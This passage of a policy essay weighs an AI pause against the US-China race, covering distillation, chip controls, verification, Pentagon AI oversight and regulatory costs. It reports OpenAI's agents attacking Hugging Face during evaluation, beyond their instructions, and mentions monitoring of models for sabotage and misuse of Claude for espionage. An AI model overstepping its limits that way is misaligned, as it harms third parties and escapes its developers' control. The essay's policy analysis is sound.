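ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that f is roughly 0.5. Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind the American frontier, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American advances. They would therefore need about 13 or 14 months to reach today's frontier by themselves. That is about twice the current gap, so they would be moving at about half their usual speed. This calculation isn't ChinaTalk's, and it depends on IFP's estimate of the benefit of copying, which has little evidence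 behind it.

At the start of a pause, f would probably be lower than that, because Chinese laboratories could go on learning from American models already released and would slow only as they exhausted them. A six-month pause in training might therefore shorten the American lead by closer to six months than three. If American companies instead kept training but held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and in ChinaTalk's view the real American lead would survive or even grow.

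The main evidence that f is well above zero is distillation, which Helen Toner (2026) defined for the Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one AI model to produce outputs that serve as training data for another. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, concentrated on coding by agents. ChinaTalk reports a later campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, also aimed largely at software engineering.

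Chinese scholars dispute calling distillation an "attack". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called it a widely accepted industry technique that Washington has recast as a security threat. The value of f is the same whether or not distillation is theft, because a laboratory that copies legitimately depends on the original just as much as one that steals.

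How much a laboratory can gain by copying is less certain. In April the White House said that distilled models don't match the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skills of a Chinese model, GLM 5.1, as an example. If Chinese developers can improve that much on what they copy, an American pause would slow them less.

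Ideas also spread without anyone copying outputs. Researchers move between companies and gossip, and a breakthrough at one laboratory encourages others to attempt the same thing. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Soon after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, several other laboratories had their own. A pause would stop American companies from showing what is possible in the work it covered. American laboratories now also use techniques that Chinese ones pioneered, but according to ChinaTalk, far fewer ideas travel in that direction.

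Chips have the opposite effect, because Chinese data centres would keep running during an American pause. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says China relies on distillation because it is short of computing power, with a tenth of America's by his estimate. In Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), he compares this to a speedboat pulling a water-skier, who slows when the boat does. That analogy would put f close to 1, which seems too high because Chinese laboratories have some computing power of their own.

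China could also respond to an American pause by concentrating its chips in a single project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observes that each country divides its chips among many companies, and that progress depends on how many chips one project can gather. Concentrating them would speed China up and make f negative. At f = −0.25, a six-month pause would set the United States back seven and a half months relative to China, more than the average lead.

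American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic has early evidence that this cut the data copiers could harvest by 90 to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards, and a coding agent's actions remain visible. If the safeguards worked completely, China would fall further behind, and f would drop because Chinese companies would rely less on American progress and so lose less in a pause. The United States would still have a longer lead after a pause than it would without the safeguards. A six-month pause that began with a 13-month lead would leave seven months even at f = 0, while one that began with a seven-month lead would leave four at f = 0.5.

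### A pause that China joins

If China paused as well, f would be 1, and the lead would not change however long the pause lasted. Sanders has asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause, so the pause he wants is not unilateral, though an act of Congress can bind only developers under American law.

Chinese officials do talk about restraint. At the United Nations Security Council on 23 September their ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", and Business Standard notes that Xi had urged strong oversight of AI at a conference in Shanghai. But calling for oversight is much less than agreeing to stop a training run. The reaction to Amodei's first essay was not encouraging either. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in a state-run newspaper, quoted a technology analyst, Xiang Ligang, who found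 it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Global Times has its own reasons to attack an American company, but the contradiction is real, because Amodei wants both to widen the lead over China and to reach a deal with it.

At the September summit, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, according to a footnote in Amodei's November essay, which welcomed both steps. The hotline doesn't commit either government to slow down. In August, IFP had suggested that American officials use the AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them, which would prepare for a joint pause without requiring one.

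Verification is currently the weakest part of the case for a joint pause. Even in the United States, outsiders can't check much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date for its delayed training run, or would see the new one. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as an employee, and calls them the key step in making any promise to slow down checkable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that American companies are already giving evaluators less access than that. Beijing seems unlikely to give foreigners more.

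Governments would need other methods, and IFP describes some they might use. Companies would use hardware that proves what a data centre is computing without revealing trade secrets, and a pilot data centre would show that this works at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. Most of the promising technology has no working prototype yet, so if the two governments wanted an agreement next year, the intelligence agencies would have to do most of the checking.

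IFP's precedent is Project Vela, the American research programme for verifying Soviet compliance with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were much harder to detect. The lesson for AI is mixed. The two powers agreed to stop the tests that each could see the other carrying out, but they continued their arms race with underground tests. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb the following year. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is far easier to notice than a training run, which from outside looks much like any other work in a data centre.

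Others prefer the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. Under it, five nuclear powers kept their weapons and other members promised not to acquire any. The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent, in which Washington would negotiate safety principles with China and other powers. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* answered that four more countries have obtained the bomb since the treaty, and that American promises of protection did more than the treaty to stop others. It also argued that an AI treaty would come too late, because Chinese hackers had already used a program built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

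The count of nuclear states is a weaker objection than it sounds, because four more in over half a century might be fewer than there would have been without a treaty. The point about open-weight models is stronger, since no treaty can recall a published model, though one might still keep the next generation from being published. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide to a pause, because it limited which countries had nuclear weapons while leaving the existing powers free to build better ones. An AI version could keep dangerous models from third parties while the United States and China kept racing.

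### Widening the lead first

If its lead gives the United States time to slow down, the country could try to widen that lead first. Widening the lead is the official purpose of much American policy on chips, and Amodei's condition for slowing down. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap.

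IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have only about ten times as much to use as Chinese developers. It attributes the difference to four ways that China gets chips or access to them. The US government has approved the sale of some powerful chips to China, smugglers bring in others, foundries abroad may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers can legally rent the best American chips through foreign cloud services. The White House says that Kimi K3 was trained that last way, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

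Amodei supports three bills to close such gaps, according to thezvi. The MATCH Act would extend controls on chip-making equipment to all of China, and its sponsors hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the limits on exports of the most advanced chips into law, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, to expose smuggling. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants limits on China's remote use of data centres. IFP thinks that tighter chip controls could add several months to the US lead and that stopping distillation could add about seven, bringing the lead to more than two years in the best case. With a 24-month lead, the United States could pause for a year and still be a year ahead even if China never slowed.

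That is a best case from an organisation that favours the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that controls had slowed China substantially, but that Washington had taken months to close obvious gaps in them. It also argued that controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. China might therefore match the best American model now and then, but lack the chips to run its own models widely. A pause that began before new controls took effect would have only today's lead to draw on.

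People in Washington told Qian that they would be more comfortable slowing down once America was further ahead, but no one could say how far ahead would be enough. By the formula, the lead must exceed d(1 − f) by whatever margin the armed forces need. But Qian suspects that a number wouldn't settle the matter, because people who fear losing to China find new reasons for the fear. Some point to China's electricity output, about twice America's, though without more advanced chips China can't turn the extra power into much more AI. Others point to Chinese researchers returning home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Neither advantage would let China surge ahead during a pause of a few months.

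### What the armed forces do with a lead

All these calculations measure a lead in months between models, which matters to defence only if the military can turn that lead into something useful. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records a debate on this between two teams of Harvard students. One argued that moving first is the best deterrent and that the country couldn't wait for perfect laws. The other replied that technical progress produces no security without the institutions, supply chains and authority to use it, and that official strategy assumes too readily that a technological lead becomes a military one.

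Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances would matter less. China is betting that these other strengths matter more. JPMorganChase's research centre describes the United States as betting on the most capable models, and China on adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems. If China is right, an American pause in training would leave much of the contest unchanged.

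The Pentagon's recent experience supports the sceptics. The switch away from Claude took about as long as the average American lead over China. Stanley said that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before GenAI.mil, and that up to two million now use the platform each week. Those figures are his own, and they don't measure whether the department fights better. But most of that growth came from giving people access to existing models, which the Pentagon could keep doing during a pause.

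Cyber operations are the main exception. A new model can search software for weaknesses without a new factory or aircraft, and IFP says that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months, so a six-month delay would span more than one doubling. In August it estimated that Chinese organisations could deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, which gave the United States about four months to repair its systems. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* values even a brief lead because it lets defenders prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. If China kept going, a pause would shorten that preparation time.

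But once the models that help American defenders are on sale, their opponents can use them to improve their own. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that studies China, found that researchers linked to the Chinese military and defence industry have published work on distilling American models without detection, and that Chinese institutions use or propose to use distilled models in surveillance and in military and cyber operations. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, warns that China's AI industry makes lasting gains from each generation of American models that its developers copy. For cyber defence, releasing models to trusted defenders first and to the public later would probably be better than either halting training or rushing to sell.

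## Does leaving AI unregulated weaken defence?

Critics of deregulation reverse Stanley's warning, arguing that weak rules themselves reduce security. A country could have the best models and still be less safe, because thieves could copy them, hostile states could rent them, AI agents could act outside their instructions, or its own forces could rely on systems that nobody had tested properly. The evidence for these dangers varies a great deal. Advocates of regulation also have to show that a rule would have prevented the harm, which is often harder than showing that the harm happened.

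AI is already partly regulated in the United States. The government controls chip exports and prosecutes computer crime, and the Pentagon writes its own contract terms. But no federal law requires companies to test or secure their frontier models, and the White House accord is voluntary.

### The argument against deregulating for speed

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes the critics' case at length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Its supporters think a state should win the race first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri sees this belief in Washington, where Senator Ted Cruz has said that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style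 rules. He sees a narrower version in Beijing, which dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI.

Abiri accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation achieves it. He thinks it could only do so if three assumptions were all true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first brings more security than fast, lightly governed release takes away.

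Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence that leads don't last. It put the best American model 9.26% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.70% ahead in February 2025. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He thinks the gap narrowed anyway because computing got cheaper, many developers published their models and researchers changed jobs. Two models with similar test scores can still be months apart, however, and the American lead has averaged about seven months. That supports his view that leads are short, but seven months isn't negligible.

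His evidence that rules cost little is weaker. In a pilot of a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 67% of the companies said it had streamlined their internal reviews. Financial companies that joined a British scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision raised 15% more money. But both were voluntary, so we can infer little from them about compulsory rules. European AI investment did grow by 80% in 2024, as he says, but the AI Act only entered into force that August, and hardly any of its duties applied yet.

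One of Abiri's examples works against him. To show that China regulates AI too, he cites Chinese regulators' roughly six-month hold on Baidu's chatbot. If American regulators did that to every new model, the Pentagon would be buying models barely ahead of China's newest. But Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, after the documentation became standard, so the delay seems to depend on how the review works. He accepts that badly designed rules can do harm.

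On the last assumption, Abiri groups the threats by when they would arrive, as Amodei did in Senate testimony in 2023. He expects misinformation and cyberattacks first, then help for people trying to make biological weapons, and later AI systems that nobody controls. Threats of the first kind have already appeared. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down, and the Justice Department has described a Russian military intelligence unit that adapted a language model to invent people who spread anti-Ukrainian messages. Abiri wants labels that record where a picture or video came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show people, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He thinks these need legislation because AI companies have volunteered to do some of them and mostly haven't.

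Critics can make their best case against Abiri while accepting most of his facts. Even a short lead can be worth having, particularly in cyber defence, and Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His remedies would also miss some of the people he worries about, since a Russian intelligence unit running its own copy of a model won't label what it produces. He also compares deregulation with well-designed rules, but Congress might write bad ones.

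Few people in this debate hold the belief in the pure form Abiri describes. Flournoy, for example, wanted the Pentagon to strengthen its guardrails while it moved faster. But Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, more or less stated it in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. He said that the risks to national security of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR. Abiri makes a good case that deregulation can weaken security, but whether a rule would have prevented the harm depends on the incident.

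### Stolen and leaked models

Opponents of a pause should worry more about theft than they seem to. A pause of a few months would use up only part of a typical American lead, but a rival that stole the weights (trained parameters) of the newest American model would erase the whole lead as soon as it got the model running. The rival could also remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently. The lead would reopen only if the rival couldn't build on the stolen model.

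Public evidence for this route is thin. Abiri cites two cases, both from 2023. In March, someone leaked LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers, and other developers quickly built their own versions. In the other case, a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum, but not the models themselves. Neither case involved a foreign state taking a frontier model.

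Security rules would have helped more with the OpenAI breach than with the LLaMA leak. OpenAI did not tell law enforcement about the breach, and the public learned of it from the press in July 2024. If the company had been required to report such incidents, the government would have known more than a year earlier. A security rule might have delayed the LLaMA leak, but in July 2023 Meta published the model's successor for anyone to download. Only a restriction on open-weight release would have stopped that, and it would be a much bigger step than requiring a company to guard its own files.

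### Attackers who use commercial models

Hostile users don't need to steal a model if they can pay to use one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that AI increases the reach and speed of familiar kinds of attack, and that attackers have begun to use agents for several stages of an attack with little human input.

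The GAO gave two examples from this year. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. In June investigators found that attackers had assigned AI agents to make malicious software harder to detect. The GAO took both cases from industry reports, and its summary does not link either to a government.

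In November 2025, Anthropic reported a clearer case of state involvement, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure because the company was describing misuse of its own product, but Anthropic had little to gain commercially from admitting that its safeguards had failed.

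Ordinary security would have been a better defence in the February case than a rule about AI models, and a government can require it of its own agencies and contractors without regulating AI companies. But the attacker used several services, so no single company would have seen everything the attacker did. A duty on AI companies to share reports of misuse would help with that. It would have added less in the Claude case, because Anthropic caught the spies and published the case voluntarily. It might matter more for companies that monitor their customers less closely.

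A duty to monitor customers would not reach attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Chinese hackers used a program that worked this way against Taiwanese government websites, and an American monitoring rule would not have covered it.

The same tools also help the defence. The GAO describes defenders who use generative AI to find weaknesses in source code and to sort quickly through large amounts of information about their networks. A rule that kept strong models from everyone would also keep them from the Pentagon's own security staff, while a rule that required companies to know who their customers are would not.

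### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Unlike theft or misuse, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had no hostile person behind it. A rule requiring government tests only before public release would have come too late, because the agents attacked while OpenAI was still evaluating them. To prevent the attack, a rule would have had to cover how companies contain their agents during development, including what those agents can reach on the internet.

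Zuckerberg's view that the market punishes careless laboratories doesn't fit this case well either. OpenAI did suffer, since it later stopped some of its work, but the victim was another company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation. Karp prefers to make companies and executives pay for damage, which would cover this case. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and a court would have to decide how much unintended behaviour a company must foresee from AI agents.

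The armed forces should care about this even if no agent ever attacks them by accident. The GAO's separate review of the Pentagon included agentic AI among the military projects it examined. An agent that ignores its limits in a company's test could also ignore them on a military network, and the Pentagon would have caused that problem by deploying it. A law aimed at OpenAI's customers would not prevent this if it exempted military use.

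### The Pentagon's own projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon applies its policy on "responsible AI". The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a May 2021 memorandum turned them into six tenets on matters such as oversight and testing. A 2022 plan set out 64 tasks to put them into practice. The policy's stated purpose is to speed up AI adoption by giving troops reasons to trust it.

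The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. According to KJZZ, the projects included systems for identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the answers:

| What the GAO asked about | Answers from the ten |
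|---|---|
| Risks in using the system in operations | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Whether the system's requirements matched the tenets | 4 said that none did |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The six offices that have found dangers in their own systems are doing what the policy asks, and the four that found none may have looked less hard. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which might explain a few of the gaps. The three officials who didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system are harder to excuse, because a system that worked in testing can go wrong when the enemy changes its tactics, and monitoring is how the users would find out.

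The GAO warned that its ten projects can't represent the whole department. In February 2026 the Pentagon counted 378 AI projects and thought the real number was probably higher, so the survey covered under 3% of them. Even if the GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with about 7% to 65% of all projects having the same problem. The officials were also describing their own work. They answered before Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, so the survey can't show how that strategy affected safeguards. The GAO did, however, update its summaries of the ten cases to March 2026.

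The findings about staff don't depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished in April. Officials thought the division was unlikely to hire while the department restructured the office above it, which since August 2025 has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council where officials discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that four of the ten offices said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time.

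The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and the division enough staff. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the GAO also asked Congress to consider requiring the department to carry out two older recommendations, one on defining who is responsible for what and the other on identifying the AI workforce.

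None of this proves that a system has failed in the field. The GAO looked at whether the department was following its own procedures and did not report accidents. But older automated weapons have gone wrong in combat. In the Iraq war in 2003, largely automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Operators who knew the system's limits and had time to question it might have stopped at least one of those launches.

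The Pentagon already had a policy that addressed most of the problems the GAO found. But as Czyz said, its tenets come from a memorandum rather than a department instruction, and few staff were in place to help offices apply them. A binding military rule might have changed this if the Pentagon had hired people to enforce it, but a new civil law on AI companies would not have.

The January strategy makes those internal checks more important. Its definition of "responsible AI" includes using models free of any company policy that could limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that such policies acted as an outside check. Without them, more depends on a division with three staff.

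### Rules for military AI in Congress

Congress usually makes rules for the armed forces through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy. The AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, mainly dealt with organisation and security. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a committee to study more advanced AI, and to write security requirements for its AI suppliers that cover theft and tampering. Those requirements are directly relevant to the theft of model weights, but they apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon.

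The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, goes further. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, and it largely endorses weapons that can kill without a person choosing each target. The draft would also write the review process from the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer drop it on their own authority.

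The directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has never clearly defined them. The committee's more specific text would require that operators be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets.

| Senate committee's proposal | Harm it could prevent | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control | An attack that continues after someone has noticed a mistake | A mistake too fast for anyone to notice |
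| Tests in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts | Sending troops a system that works only on a test range | Faults in systems that testers have no time to examine |
| A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | The same fault appearing in a second service | The first accident |
| A ban on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | A nuclear attack that a machine starts | Bad advice from AI to the person who decides |

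Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out. The committee's text is less specific about surveillance inside the United States than several rival proposals, even though this was one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to accept. The rules would bind only the Pentagon, so they would do nothing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

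The committee would assign the required testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. A strict testing rule with few testers could delay good systems or become a formality, and either would be bad for the armed forces.

Support for the text crosses party lines more than the wider argument about AI does. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. In September, Reed, Coons and Mark Warner wrote that recent events made them worry that agencies were putting speed and "experimentation" ahead of governance. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for robust guardrails in the final act.

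The act has stalled. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, and senators had not taken the bill up since. Staff from the two armed services committees were still trying to finish a compromise when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. Senator Tim Kaine expects the act and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

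If Congress hasn't passed the act by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. That would delay the rules but might not weaken them, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The spending bill matters as much as the act, since it sets how much money the testing office gets.

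## What do pauses and targeted rules cost civilian innovation?

The testing that senators want for military AI would cost the Pentagon money. Rules for AI companies would mostly cost civilians, including the companies, the businesses that build on their models and the people who would otherwise have had new products sooner. Opponents of regulation tend to call all of this lost innovation, but it combines four separate costs:

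- Delay: useful products arrive late.
- Compliance spending: companies pay for tests, paperwork and security staff.
- Barriers to new firms: a large company can afford to follow the rule and a newcomer can't.
- Uncertainty: companies and investors hold back because they don't know what the law will be.

A pause mainly causes delay, while a targeted rule mainly causes compliance spending. Either can cause the other two costs if legislators draft it badly.

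| Cost | Under a pause | Under a targeted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | At least as long as the pause, for the work it covers | None from a duty to report; weeks or months if companies must wait for a test or approval |
| Compliance spending | Low, though salaries and computer leases still cost money | The main cost, and it recurs |
| Barriers to new firms | High if everyone must stop; low if only the leaders must | High if every firm pays the same; low if small firms are exempt |
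| Uncertainty | High if the pause ends on a condition; low if it ends on a date | High until legislators agree on a text and regulators explain it |

Delay does more harm when a technology is improving quickly. If an AI tool that would save a group of hospitals $10 million a year arrives six months late, the hospitals miss $5 million in savings once. If a pause sets the whole field back six months, AI tools stay six months behind where they would have been until developers catch up. A pause on training leaves existing models on sale, so a business that has barely started using them would lose less than one that needs the newest models.

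A pause on only the largest training runs might even help smaller firms, because they could catch up while the leaders waited. A pause on all training would protect whoever was ahead when it began. A halt to building data centres, which one bill in Congress proposes, would probably also favour the leaders, since they already have the most computers and everyone else would compete for the rest.

Companies couldn't plan around the halt in the Sanders and Casar bill because it has no fixed end date. But they face uncertainty without a law too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors before its stock-market listing that a serious incident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. Investors might prefer a moderate law now to a harsh one that Congress rushes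 through after a disaster.

State laws add to the confusion, because nobody knows which of them a federal law would replace. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the company's own proposals. But Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill Anthropic was showing to Congress in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days, an Anthropic official said the company would change that wording. Small firms can hardly plan for the outcome while one of the companies proposing the law is still changing its position.

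### What the AI Act would cost companies

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance for high-risk systems, meaning AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or running infrastructure. For an average system costing about €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked, which together come to 5% to 9% of the system's cost. A business that used the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

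A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for keeping products up to standard) would face a much larger bill. Andrea Renda and colleagues, in a study supporting the Commission's assessment, estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products usually have such procedures already. A newcomer with a single €170,000 product would pay more to set up the system than for the product itself, while a company with 100 such products would pay €1,930 to €3,300 per product for setup.

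These figures are forecasts, made before any company had complied and before legislators had settled the final text. The researchers listed the duties in the proposal, estimated how many hours each would take and multiplied the hours by typical wages.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, used the same study to reach a far higher figure. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), he calculated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He did this by adding 17% to the cost of all AI investment. Renda and two colleagues replied that 17% was the maximum, and applied only to high-risk systems from companies that had no suitable procedures in place. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If the true share is 10%, even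 the full 17% averages out at 1.7% of AI spending. The Act's cost looks modest for most companies, but it could be prohibitive for a start-up with one high-risk product.

None of this measures what a frontier laboratory would pay. A better guide is the monitoring that OpenAI voluntarily introduced this summer, which uses software to check its models' activity for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the model activity it covers. It also causes small delays, because staff are expected to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A law requiring such monitoring would cost a laboratory far more than the form-filling in the Commission's estimates, although OpenAI evidently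 thinks the monitoring is worth the money.

### Evidence by analogy from the GDPR

The best measurements of how a European technology law affected new products are for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. They are evidence about AI only by analogy.

In the 2018 working-paper version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. They estimated that after the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. The data cover only about four months under the GDPR, and anything else that favoured American start-ups in the summer of 2018 would also look like an effect of the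 law.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market, and in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, half as many new ones appeared. Using an economic model, they estimated that in the long run people would use apps about a third less and lose about a third of the benefit they get from them. They considered the objection that most apps are worthless, but reasoned that because nobody can tell beforehand which apps will succeed, halving the number of new ones also loses some future hits. Unlike the app counts, the long-run estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

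The GDPR also made data more expensive for established firms. Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that the law led EU firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less processing than comparable American firms. They estimated that this was equivalent to a 20% rise in the price of data.

These studies are limited evidence about AI regulation for three reasons. First, the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas a rule on testing the largest models would apply to a handful of developers. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which could cover thousands of small suppliers. Second, the studies measure what the law cost but don't value the privacy it protected. Third, the GDPR didn't halt anything, so the studies provide no evidence about the delay a pause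 would cause. The findings are compatible with supporting tests of the largest models, but harder to reconcile with EU-style rules for all uses of AI.

### Do frontier rules protect the largest companies?

People often suspect that companies asking for regulation want to keep rivals out. More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that critics soon accused them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, and thought the criticism had some merit. Tech Trenches argued that under Amodei's own proposals, a company that has just raised $81 billion could afford government tests and resident evaluators, but a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier would have to pay the same with a fraction of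 the money.

A fixed compliance cost burdens a small company more than a large one. Suppose that meeting a frontier rule costs $50 million a year (an invented figure). That is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic raised in its listing, but 5% of the funds of a rival that has raised $1 billion. A waiting period has a similar effect, since three months without sales hurts a newcomer with one model and no other income more than a company with a dozen products.

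The GDPR offers some evidence here too, again by analogy. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. Use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The initial drop was probably due in part to caution about how strictly regulators would enforce the law. If so, early and clear guidance would reduce the entrenchment of large suppliers as well as the uncertainty.

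The usual way to limit the burden on innovation is to exempt small firms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports this as part of a wider case for surgical rules, because he thinks government intervention can destroy economic value and often backfires. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that he cites California's and New York's frontier laws, which apply their requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. But start-ups dispute that such a threshold spares them extra work, and Lawfare suggests judging a law by how it affects them in practice.

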